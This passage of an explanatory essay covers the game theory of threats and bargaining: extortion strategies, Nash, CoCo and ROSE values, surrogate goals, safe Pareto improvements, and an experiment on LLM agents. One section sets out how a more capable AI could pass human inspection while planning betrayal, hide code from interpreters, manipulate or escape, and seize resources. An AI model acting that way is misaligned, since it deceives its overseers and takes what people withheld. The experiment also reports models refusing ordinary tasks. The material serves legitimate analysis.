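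| Extortion factor | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent uses this generous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.11, 1.22 |

At a factor of 3, an opponent that stands firm loses about 0.5, and the extortioner loses about 1.5. An extortioner that reads this strategy before choosing its factor will choose 1.

Chen and Fu also find that extortion is less reliable when mutual defection gives the players more in total than one-sided cooperation does. An extortioner can then end up with less than its opponent.

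Two players that both know these strategies can use them to maintain cooperation. A related strategy lets either player set the other's average score anywhere from 1 to 3, whatever the other does. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the paper, Press proposes a treaty in which each player sets the other's score to 3. Neither can raise its own score by cheating, and each can punish a violation by lowering the other's score.

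### What later studies of extortion found

Press and Dyson called the adapting opponent "evolutionary", but they studied only two players. In the same discussion, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out that a successful strategy spreads through a population and increasingly meets copies of itself. If two extortioners each insist on three times the other's gain, neither gains anything and both get 1.

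*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) showed that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) found that extortion succeeds only in very small populations, and that evolution favors generous strategies instead. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), extortion can't be the outcome of evolution within one population, though it can help cooperation emerge.

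Extortion is more likely to succeed if the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it, because extortioners then don't meet each other. This is closer to one strong agent dealing with many weaker ones.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. Chen and Fu report that in earlier experiments, computer programs using extortion outscored their human opponents, but people cooperated much less with them, which lowered the programs' own scores. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played for longer and knew they faced a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity, and by the end more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. People may have given in because they thought punishing a computer would not change its behavior.

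### When punishment costs almost nothing

In the threat game, carrying out a threat lowers the threatener's payoff by 1. A more capable threatener may be able to do the same harm with a smaller loss to itself. It then has less to lose by threatening targets that might refuse, and accurate code reading protects those targets less.

| Cost of carrying out the threat | Threatening everyone is profitable if the share of payers exceeds | With half of targets payers, threatener spares apparent refusers only if its accuracy exceeds |
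|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 99.75% |

If harming the target would not change the threatener's own payoff, the threatener also no longer needs a commitment. After a refusal, it has no reason not to do the harm, so extortion is now one of the subgame-perfect equilibria even if neither agent can read the other's code. If the threatener would gain from doing the harm, extortion is the only such equilibrium, and the demand comes with a warning rather than a threat.

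A target can try to make punishment damaging to the threatener again. Suppose the threatener loses 0.1 by doing the harm, but the target's program would respond by destroying something the threatener values at 3. The threatener's total loss rises to 3.1, and the target has to refuse only 57% of the time, instead of 98%, to make threats unprofitable. But this response is itself a threat, and a much stronger agent may be able to disable the target before it can respond.

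### Taking without asking

So far, an agent could get the payment only if the target handed it over. A strong enough agent can take it by force. Suppose the stronger agent loses 1 unit in seizing the 4 units and does another 2 units of damage to the target. The payoffs are then (3, −6).

Refuser no longer gets 0 against an agent that can seize the payment. The agent reads Refuser's code and seizes the payment, because that gets it 3 and leaving Refuser alone gets it nothing. Refusing deters only threateners that need the target to comply.

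The target can still bargain, because a seizure wastes 3 units. The target would lose 6, while the stronger agent would seize 4 and come out only 3 ahead, so both prefer any payment between 3 and 6. If the target thinks an even split of the 3 units saved is fair, it should pay 4.5. It can then answer a demand for 6 by paying with probability just under one half, so that the stronger agent expects slightly less than 4.5 from making that demand.

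Political scientists use a similar model for war. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes war as a costly lottery, in which each side has some chance of winning the whole disputed item and both bear costs from fighting. It credits James Fearon with introducing this model to international relations in the 1990s. In the model, the item is worth v to both sides, the challenger would win with probability p, and fighting costs the challenger k and the target d. The challenger prefers a peaceful transfer of x to war if x > pv − k, and the target prefers it if x < pv + d. The values of x between these limits form the bargaining range.

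For an item worth 10, with a cost of 1 to each side, the range is as follows.

| Challenger's chance of winning | Smallest transfer it prefers to war | Largest transfer the target prefers to war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |

Greater strength shifts the range but doesn't narrow it, because its width is always k + d. A target with only a 10% chance of winning can still hold out for almost 2 of the 10 units if it can commit to fighting for them. But a challenger that commits first can demand nearly everything.

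### Why strong challengers' threats fail

Strong challengers sometimes have to fight, which is puzzling if a peaceful bargain is always available. Sechser's explanation is that a challenger can't see how determined the target is, so it must weigh larger gains against a greater risk of war. He argues that power makes challengers bolder, so powerful challengers' threats may succeed no more often than those of weaker ones, and perhaps less often.

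For example, suppose the item is worth 10 and the challenger would win a war half the time. War itself would lower a determined target's payoff by 1 and an irresolute target's by 4, and the two types are equally common. Either type would give up 6 to avoid war, but only an irresolute target would give up 9.

| Challenger's cost of war | Average gain from demanding 6 | Average gain from demanding 9 | Chance of war under the better demand |
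|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.5 | 50% |

A challenger that would suffer smaller losses in a fight demands more, and its threats succeed less often. Sechser also argues that threats succeed more often when challengers believe the target is determined, because they then ask for less. In the example, a challenger that would suffer losses of 1 goes back to demanding 6 once it thinks more than three fifths of targets are determined.

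Sechser illustrates the problem with the Soviet Union's demands on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands and a new border to protect Leningrad from a German attack. He believed the Finns wouldn't dare resist, and he made few concessions. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. It eventually gained more territory than it had demanded, but perhaps 127,000 of its soldiers died.

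A challenger that could read the target's true cost of fighting would avoid such wars. It would demand just under 6 from determined targets and just under 9 from irresolute ones. Nearly all of the combined saving from avoiding war would go to the challenger.

The prospect of further demands can also make a target refuse. Suppose that each time the target in the threat game gives in to a demand for 4, another demand for 4 follows with probability f, while refusing leads to a single harm of 8 and no further demands. A target that always gives in then loses 4/(1 − f) on average, so refusing is better if f is above one half. A strong threatener can make new demands whenever it likes, while a weak one may have few chances. The strong threatener can commit in its code to making no more demands, provided the target can verify that no later version of the program will drop the commitment.

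### Why good decision theory does not guarantee good treatment

Some people hope that a far more capable AI system would leave humanity a share of what it controls if it followed a policy-level decision theory. Agents that follow such a theory refuse threats and cooperate with copies of themselves, so perhaps they would also keep a bargain with the people who built them.

One argument against the hope that a more capable agent will cooperate with people is that a functional agent gives something up only if the other side's behavior depends on its doing so. Such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but it would take both if the predictor filled the opaque box regardless of its choice. Similarly, it would defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. People who have released a powerful system without being able to predict it are in the same position as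 the rock, because their behavior does not depend on whether the system cooperates.

Suppose the system is still locked up and people can choose whether to release it. In the argument, this is an optimistic assumption, since the system might manipulate them or escape, and competitive pressure might lead them to release it anyway. But even if their choice is free, it has to depend on what the system will actually do long after its release. If they think there is a 50% chance that it will give them half of everything, they might prefer to release it rather than wait for a worse system. But a system that intends to betray them would look the same, and it would get twice as much by keeping everything.

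Suppose people release a system only if it passes their inspection. A system that would hand over half of what it gains passes with probability a, and one that would keep everything passes with probability b. Handing over half is better for the system only if b < a/2, meaning that the inspection passes systems that would keep everything less than half as often as systems that would hand over half. If people asked for only a tenth, the condition would be b < 0.9a, so people who are poor at reading code can partly compensate by asking for less.

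A capable system would also have a reason to defeat the inspection, because although being readable helps it if it means to keep its promise, it gains more by looking trustworthy and then breaking it. It could hide code in a part of its program that people can't interpret. A more capable agent might find that code and see that the system cooperates with anyone able to read it fully, so the system could betray people and still trade with others. Those others might refuse on principle to deal with a traitor, but that would deter the system only if they had more to offer than the half it gained by betraying people.

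People would also have to state exactly what they wanted in the system's internal terms, and check that its promise referred to the same thing. On this argument, anyone able to do all this could probably build a system that treated people well without a bargain.

The argument is strongest for a single, irreversible release. People who handed over resources gradually, and stopped if the system failed to do its part, would not need to know its long-term intentions as well. This would work only as long as the system did better by keeping the bargain than by seizing the remaining resources.

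## How much bargaining solutions pay for threats

Two agents that want to avoid a fight can agree to settle it with a bargaining solution, a formula that picks one of the outcomes they could reach together. The choice depends on which outcomes are possible and on the disagreement point, which is the payoffs the agents would get if they failed to agree. Most solutions give more to the agent with less to lose from failure, so an agent can gain by making failure worse for the other, even if the harm never happens.

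### The disagreement point

The best-known solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. If u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs from agreement and d₁ and d₂ the payoffs from failure, the product is

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 to divide, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. The product of their gains from agreeing is largest when each takes 5. If Alice would get 4 from someone else after a failure, the product is largest when she takes 7, which is her 4 plus half of the remaining 6. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash assumes that both players are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences fully.

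The result also depends on whether the players can pay each other. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two hot-dog vendors who choose each day between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and they share the customers if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If they can't pay each other, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for the beach, which gives them $420 and $140 on average. If they can, the $3 vendor should always take the beach and the other the airport. Together they earn $680, $280 more than without an agreement, and they split the gain equally to end up with $440 and $240.

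Economists have proposed several rivals to the Nash solution, but Kalai and Kalai point out that the major ones all agree once players can pay each other in money that both value equally. Each player gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what agreement saves. If T is the largest total the players can reach, player 1 gets

d₁ + (T − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (T + d₁ − d₂)/2.

Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs matters here, so a player gains as much from lowering the other player's by 2 as from raising its own by 2.

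### Choosing what to threaten

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's bargaining solution to situations in which threats play a role. Each player first chooses what it will do if there is no agreement. The players then apply the Nash solution, with the payoffs from those two choices as the disagreement point. Both know this when they choose, so each picks the threat that will get it the best bargain.

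In the threat game with payments allowed, the threatener wants to maximize its own disagreement payoff minus the target's, and the target wants to minimize this difference. The table shows the difference.

| | Threatener leaves target alone | Threatener harms target |
|---|---|---|
| **Target pays** | 8 | 15 |
| **Target refuses** | 0 | 7 |

Harm is better for the threatener in both rows, and refusal is better for the target in both columns, so the disagreement point is (−1, −8). Leaving the target alone raises the total payoff from −9 to 0. The players split this gain equally, 4.5 each, which gives (3.5, −3.5). The target gives up 3.5 units to avoid the harm, even though the threatener never carries it out.

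If carrying out the threat would lower the target's payoff by H and the threatener's by c, the payment is (H − c)/2 as long as H is larger than c. The payment does not depend on the original demand for 4.

The model works only if threats are binding. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts. Agents that can read each other's code don't need the repetition, because the threatener can show a program that carries out the threat whenever talks fail.

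### The CoCo value

Nash's 1950 version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games* derives his solution both from a model of the negotiation and from axioms, general conditions that only one solution satisfies. For games with payments, Kalai and Kalai derive a solution from axioms and call it the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value.

The CoCo value is based on splitting every game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players get the average of their original payoffs, so their interests are identical. In the competitive part, each gets half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's CoCo value is the highest payoff in the cooperative part plus the payoff it can guarantee itself in the competitive part. In the threat game, the highest average is 0 and the threatener can guarantee itself 3.5 in the competitive part, so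 the CoCo value is again (3.5, −3.5).

When both players know all the payoffs, it is the only value that satisfies five axioms:

- The players reach the largest possible total.
- Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs adds the same constant to its value.
- A player whose payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome doesn't end up with a lower value.
- A new action that only mixes existing actions at random changes nothing.
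- A player never loses by gaining an extra action.

The third axiom limits which threats raise the threatener's payoff. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), one player can choose between (2, 2) and an outcome that leaves the other with 0. If this punishment doesn't lower the punisher's own payoff, the CoCo value is (3, 1). If it hurts the punisher more than the other player, the value is (2, 2). Similarly, if doing harm in the threat game lowered the threatener's payoff by 20, the CoCo value would be (0, 0), although a threatener that had already committed itself could still get 4. This is close to a view in Luce and Raiffa, which Schelling rejected, that a threat must hurt the target more than the threatener.

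The last axiom discourages players from disabling themselves. Suppose two neighbors share a lawn, and if exactly one of them waters it, that one gets 1 and the other gets 5. The CoCo value is (3, 3), so the neighbor who doesn't water pays the other 2. If one neighbor's sprinkler breaks, the CoCo value stays at (3, 3). If the solution instead gave 5 to the neighbor who can't water and 1 to the other, each would want to break their own sprinkler first.

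Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, characterize a value for any number of players that matches the CoCo value when there are two. Another version of *Cooperative Strategic Games* defines a group as having an effective threat if it can guarantee itself a higher total payoff than everyone else combined, whatever the others do. One axiom gives all players the same amount if no group has an effective threat. The threatener in the threat game has an effective threat because it can guarantee itself a lead of 7.

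### Paying for weapons

A bargaining solution that rewards threats also gives players a reason to find worse ones. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, gives the example of a player who gains an option that it is indifferent to using but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under the CoCo value, the first player can demand $500 for not using it.

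Suppose Alice and Bob can each spend 2 on a weapon like the threatener's, which takes 8 from the other and costs 1 to use. If they settle everything by the CoCo value, their payoffs are as follows.

| | Bob builds no weapon | Bob builds one |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice builds no weapon** | 0, 0 | −3.5, 1.5 |
| **Alice builds one** | 1.5, −3.5 | −2, −2 |

Each does better by building, whatever the other does. They both spend 2, and their threats cancel out.

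Diffractor blames the axiom that having extra actions never hurts a player, and uses the game of Chicken to show that it should fail. If a car came without a steering wheel, through no fault of the driver, any sensible opponent would swerve. If the driver can steer, the opponent will ask him to swerve some of the time, so being able to steer lowers the driver's payoff. It may likewise make sense to pay someone who can't help doing harm, but that is no reason to pay someone who could choose not to do it.

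The essay itself suggests changing the disagreement point. Each player's fallback must be its best response to the other's, so neither can choose one merely to hurt the other. The players may coordinate their fallbacks with a shared random signal, so the disagreement point is a correlated equilibrium. In the threat game, the only such equilibrium is for the target to refuse and the threatener to leave it alone, so the solution is (0, 0).

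But many games have more than one such fallback. In Chicken, either driver could be the one who swerves, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose. A commenter on the essay also objected that an agent that chooses whole policies cares about what its fallback gets it in the bargain, not whether the fallback would be its best response at the time. The commenter added that agents would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining, so that a harsher fallback became their best response.

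### How the ROSE value works

The ROSE value, a later proposal by the same author, starts from a case in which Bob chooses an action and Alice's only option is to pay him.

| Bob's action | Bob's payoff | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Work for himself | 5 | 0 |
| Help Alice | 3 | 6 |
| Harm Alice | 4 | −8 |

Bob would work for himself if Alice paid him nothing. She should therefore pay him 2, plus a trivial amount so that he prefers helping her. Bob then gets 5 and Alice gets 4. Under the CoCo value, Bob would get 10.5 and Alice −1.5, because he could threaten to harm her.

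The paper proves that this is the only acceptable solution in such cases. The proof requires a solution to give both players at least what they can secure alone and to reach the largest total. Bob must never gain by losing actions, and adding duplicate actions or a power to destroy payoffs at no cost must not change the outcome.

1. Suppose Bob can only help Alice or press a button that gives him 5 and her 4. He can secure 5 by pressing it, and she can secure 4 by paying nothing. The largest total is 9, so the solution must be (5, 4).
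2. Now let Bob also destroy any part of either player's payoff. By assumption, this changes nothing.
3. Bob can now produce the results of his other two actions by pressing the button and destroying part of the payoffs. Adding those actions therefore changes nothing either.
4. Take away the button and the power to destroy. Bob can't gain from this, but he can still secure 5 by working for himself. He therefore gets 5, and Alice gets the remaining 4.

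When both players can act, the ROSE value averages over who moves first. ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction".

1. The first player chooses an action, or the probabilities of several, and the other player sees this choice.
2. The other player would now do whatever is best for itself. The first player pays it just enough to do what is best for the two of them together.
3. The first player therefore keeps the best total available after its action, minus the best payoff the other could get alone. It picks the action that makes this surplus largest. Call the result S₁.
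4. The other player then offers the first player S₁ in return for doing its part in the outcome with the largest total, T, and keeps the rest.

If S₂ is the surplus player 2 could extract by moving first, player 1's average payoff is

(T + S₁ − S₂)/2.

In the threat game, leaving the target alone gives the threatener a surplus of 0. Doing harm lowers the best total to −9 and the target's best payoff to −8, so the threatener's surplus is −1. S₁ is therefore 0. The target's surplus is 0 if it refuses and −4 if it pays, so S₂ is also 0. The ROSE value is (0, 0).

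A more general theorem covers games in which every player also gains the power to destroy the others' payoffs, up to some limit, at no cost and alongside any other action. This power leaves everyone's ROSE value unchanged, however high the limit is, because destroying 8 units of the target's payoff lowers both the best total and the target's best payoff by 8, so the surplus stays the same.

The next table shows what the threatener receives under each solution if its own payoff from doing the harm changes.

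| Threatener's payoff from doing harm | CoCo value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 3.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

With an equilibrium fallback, a tiny change in the threatener's preferences raises the payment from 0 to more than 4. The ROSE value compensates the threatener only for what it gives up by not carrying out the threat. But this offers little protection against an agent that can rewrite its own preferences. If the threatener changed its preferences so that it gained 7 from causing the harm, its ROSE value would be 7.

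Unlike the CoCo value, the ROSE value rewards a neighbor for having a broken sprinkler. Both values give the neighbors (3, 3) while both sprinklers work. If one breaks, the ROSE value gives 1 to the neighbor who can still water and 5 to the other, so each neighbor would gain 2 by having the only broken sprinkler. Compared with the CoCo value, the ROSE value gives agents less reason to build weapons but more reason to limit their own options.

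### Conditional threats and the baker

The theorem covers harm that the threatener can do regardless of what the target does, but Punisher's harm depends on the target's answer. The author acknowledges that the ROSE value doesn't resist such threats. If the threatener can submit Punisher as its action, the target's best reply is to pay. The target then gets −4, and the total stays at 0. The threatener's surplus rises to 4 and its ROSE value to 2.

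| What the threatener can do | CoCo, harm of 8 | ROSE, harm of 8 | CoCo, harm of 80 | ROSE, harm of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the target or leave it alone | 3.5 | 0 | 39.5 | 0 |
| Also punish refusal of a demand for 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 39.5 | 2 |
| Also punish refusal of any demand | 3.5 | 4 | 39.5 | 40 |

The author's defense is that the reward for such threats is proportional to what the threatener takes, not to how much the threats would hurt. The middle row supports this. But if the target can pay any amount and the threatener's program can insist on it, a worse harm supports a larger demand, and the ROSE value is slightly above the CoCo value. This weakness is serious for programs that read each other, because they can easily make harm conditional.

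Resisting unconditional threats also has a drawback. Suppose a baker has a loaf worth $4 to Alice, and he can either give it to her or bin it. He gains nothing by binning it, so under the ROSE value she pays him one cent. Under the CoCo value she would pay $2. If the ingredients cost $1, an honest baker who relies on the ROSE value loses 99 cents.

He could phone Alice before he bakes. Not baking would then save him $1, so she would have to promise him $1.01. If there were only an even chance that she would want the loaf, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she did. This covers his costs but leaves him almost no profit, and it works only if they agree before he bakes.

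The baker does better if he can commit to a price and to throwing the loaf away unless Alice pays it. The ROSE value then gives him $2, half of what the loaf is worth to her. In the last row of the table, the threatener also gets half of the harm it could do. A binding price helps the baker for the same reason that a binding demand helps the threatener, and the formula is the same for both.

One defender of the ROSE value doubts that a solution should resist all conditional harm. An owner whose gold could be stolen can make the theft worse for the thief by defending the house. That defense is also conditional harm, and a thief who ignored it would take the gold without giving up anything in return.

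### When there are several ROSE points

Without a common currency, the players need an exchange rate between their payoffs. They can try a rate, work out the ROSE value as if they could pay each other at that rate, and check whether they could reach that result without payment. An outcome that passes this check is a ROSE point. Some games have several, and Alice and Bob may prefer different ones.

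Every ROSE point in a two-player bargaining problem is at least as good for both players as tossing a coin and letting the winner choose, provided the loser can still walk away. This guarantee narrows the dispute. The author suggests bargaining over which ROSE point to use, then repeating this for any disagreement that remains, with each round's result as the fallback for the next. The amount in dispute should shrink quickly, though the author hasn't proved it. A critic replied that a stubborn player could still threaten to destroy everything over the small amount still in dispute.

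### Adopting the same solution

Suppose the threatener's program demands its CoCo value and does harm if the target refuses, while the target's program offers only what the ROSE value gives for unconditional harm. The threatener demands 3.5 and the target offers nothing, so the threatener does the harm and the payoffs are (−1, −8). Either formula would have prevented the harm if both programs had used it.

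Agents can't determine which bargaining solution to use just by reading each other's code. Kalai and Kalai note that games with commitments have many equilibria, and they propose the CoCo value as a focal point, an outcome that players may settle on because it stands out. In their arbitration procedure, each player accepts or declines arbitration and commits to what it will do if either declines. In one equilibrium of the threat game, both accept, with the threatener committed to harm and the target to refusal if either declines, and the threatener gets 3.5 while the target gets −3.5. In another, both decline, the threatener leaves the target alone, and both get 0.

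Which solution stands out can depend on the setting. Kalai and Kalai think that neighbors who share a lawn may find the CoCo value fair, but that it may seem unfair for someone to charge a neighbor for watering a lawn that she alone owns. Simplicity may also matter. The CoCo value is unique and easy to compute when both players know the payoffs, whereas the ROSE value was introduced without an efficient method for computing it.

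Agents are most likely to agree on a solution before they know which side of a threat they will be on. An agent with an even chance of being threatener or target expects 0 from the threat game under either formula. But if everyone uses the CoCo value, it also expects to spend 2 on a weapon. It therefore has reason to prefer the ROSE value, at least where harm can't be made conditional. An agent that already has a weapon prefers the CoCo value.

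The two agents must also put the same payoffs into the formula. A threatener that would lose 1 by doing harm can raise its CoCo value from 3.5 to 4 by convincing the target that it would lose nothing. If it convinces the target that it would gain 2 from the harm, its ROSE value rises from 0 to 2. When players have private information, Kalai and Kalai rely on everyone being able to observe the relevant payoffs after the game. A vendor's sales can be observed then, but a threatener's loss from harm it never did may stay hidden.

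## Surrogate goals: redirecting threats to something harmless

When a threatener and a target use different bargaining formulas, they can still end up at (−1, −8). A surrogate goal can make this result less harmful, though it doesn't settle their disagreement. The target's owner, or principal, gives its agent the extra goal of preventing an event that would not hurt the principal. If the agent cares about this event exactly as much as the real harm, a threatener can threaten to cause the event instead. The principal then loses nothing if the agent refuses.

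The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld. Baumann named it a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In his example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, since the sphere would horrify her, but if she refuses and Bob makes it, she is still alive. Baumann doubts that people can change their goals this way, but thinks it is more realistic for advanced AI systems.

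### What changes in the threat game

Suppose the harmless event is the threatener burning 1 unit of its own money. Carrying out either threat lowers the threatener's payoff by 1, and the agent treats either one as a loss of 8. The agent therefore pays as often as before, but a failed threat now leads to payoffs of (−1, 0) instead of (−1, −8). The table shows the average results after a threat is made.

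| Agent's policy | Threatener's payoff from either threat | Principal's loss from a real threat | Principal's loss from a threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Refuses half the time | 1.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Refuses 80% of the time | 0 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Always refuses | −1 | 8 | 0 |

A surrogate goal does nothing for a principal whose agent always gives in to threats. It helps most when the agent often refuses, and Baumann notes that a principal can combine it with any other defense against extortion. Refusing 80% of the time did little to limit the loss when a demand arrived, but adding a surrogate goal cuts that loss from 7.2 to 0.8.

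A surrogate goal should not interfere with the agent's other goals. Baumann chose an unusual sphere because such spheres hardly ever occur, so Alice can live normally while nobody threatens her. Preventing murder would be a poor surrogate goal, because Bob could target both that goal and Alice's own survival with one death threat. Baumann also prefers a goal without an upper limit, such as keeping platinum spheres as small as possible. A threatener who wants to make a stronger threat can then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. Alternatively, the agent could care about the event only when it results from a threat, but it would then have to distinguish threats from trade.

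### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) turned the idea into a more general theory. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. To know whether a deal does this, the parties usually need to know what would happen without it. In the game of Chicken described earlier, tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth 2 to each driver, but a driver who is sure that the other will swerve expects 5. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that if both drivers are this confident, no such deal appeals to both. Each driver also has a reason to feign such confidence.

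Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by assuming that principals can't or won't assign probabilities to how their representatives will play. Let Γ be the original game and Γ′ a game that the principals tell their representatives to play instead. Π(Γ) is the outcome the representatives would reach in Γ, and u gives the principals' own payoffs. Γ′ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, for every principal,

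u(Π(Γ′)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

A deal that is better only on average doesn't qualify.

In their main example, two countries discover oil in the desert between them. Each can send an army or only its leader, and each can demand the desert or let the other have it. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so sending an army is better whatever the other country does. If both send armies and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts more than itself.

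The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to send no army and to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as war.

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the unarmed commissions play for | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first country | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second country | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
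| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers with or without armies, so they should make the same choices. If the countries would have gone to war, their leaders now make rival claims instead, and each country gets 1. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got with armies. The parliaments don't need to estimate how likely war was.

Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives a matching one. Otherwise, its commission must send an army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that read each other can support any safe Pareto improvement as an equilibrium, provided the original way of playing gives each player at least its minmax payoff. Some of these promises don't need readable code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check by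 watching the game, such as disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. A promise to dislike a harmless clash as much as a war is much harder to observe.

The theory makes two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing such actions doesn't affect their other choices. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Schelling showed with focal points that names can matter, but Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects play belongs in the description of the game.

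Requiring certainty rules out some attractive deals. In another of their games, the representatives may settle on (4, 0) or (0, 4), although (3, 3) is also possible. If the first two outcomes are equally likely, each principal expects 2 and would gain from fixing (3, 3) in advance. But this is not a safe improvement, because whoever would have got 4 loses 1.

Payments between the players make more safe improvements possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper describes a version of Chicken in which both drivers get −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede completely, which gives the first 8 and the second nothing, but swerving is always better for the second. The drivers agree to write their moves on paper first and then convert them into real moves and payments. If only the first driver writes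 "dare" (don't swerve), the second concedes and the first pays the second 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Similar arrangements for the other outcomes move every payoff halfway towards 5, so if both write "dare", each gets −2 instead of −9. In tests on randomly generated games, such payments made safe improvements much more common.

### Surrogate goals in language models

A language model that knows a threat is harmless may not respond to it as it would to a real one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they respond to a real threat. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging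 rumors about him or to burn as much money as spreading them would cost. Each scenario also has a threat that should worry nobody. The model decides whether the target should give in, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it says yes.

They first had to adjust how the models responded to threats in general. Some models seemed never to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often gave in to these as much as to real ones. The researchers suspect this comes from the training text, where someone who makes a seemingly pointless threat, such as baking nine very salty loaves, probably has a reason to think the other person would mind. They therefore told the models to ignore pointless threats and give in to highly effective ones.

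They then compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- **Prompting.** A written instruction explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to respond to a threat to burn money as it would to the matching real threat. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 in this way in April 2024, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
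- **Three-step scaffolding.** A program asks the model whether a text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the program asks the model in a new conversation to rewrite it as the real threat. In a third conversation, it asks for a response to the rewritten text.
- **Scaffolding with fine-tuned translation.** The steps are the same, but a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task does the rewriting.

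Scaffolding uses separate conversations so that the model never sees the harmless threat when it decides how to respond. If detection and translation worked perfectly, the model would have to respond to the harmless threat in the same way as the real one.

The researchers measured each method's error as the squared difference between the probability of giving in to the harmless threat under that method and the original probability of giving in to the real one. Fine-tuning had the smallest error, followed closely by three-step scaffolding, and the simple prompt did much worse. Scaffolding with fine-tuned translation also did better than the prompt. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to translate the threat.

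The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. An agent with a badly implemented goal might, for example, waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The last column gives the approximate change in how often models acted to save the money.

| Method | Match between responses to harmless and real threats | Change when there is no threat |
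|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | A little over 5% |
| Prompt, without written reasoning | Much worse | More than 10% |

Fine-tuning and scaffolding also had little or no effect on general ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not have this effect on GPT-4. Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step method because it has the fewest side effects.

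Even a small difference in how an agent responds to the two threats could make a threatener return to the real one. If the agent pays half the time under the real threat but only 47% of the time under the harmless one, the threatener expects 1.5 from the first and 1.35 from the second. It would switch to the harmless threat only if it had to burn less than about 0.72 instead of 1. The experiment did not include threateners that could choose between the two threats, so it measured how well models can imitate their own responses but not whether a threatener would choose the harmless threat.

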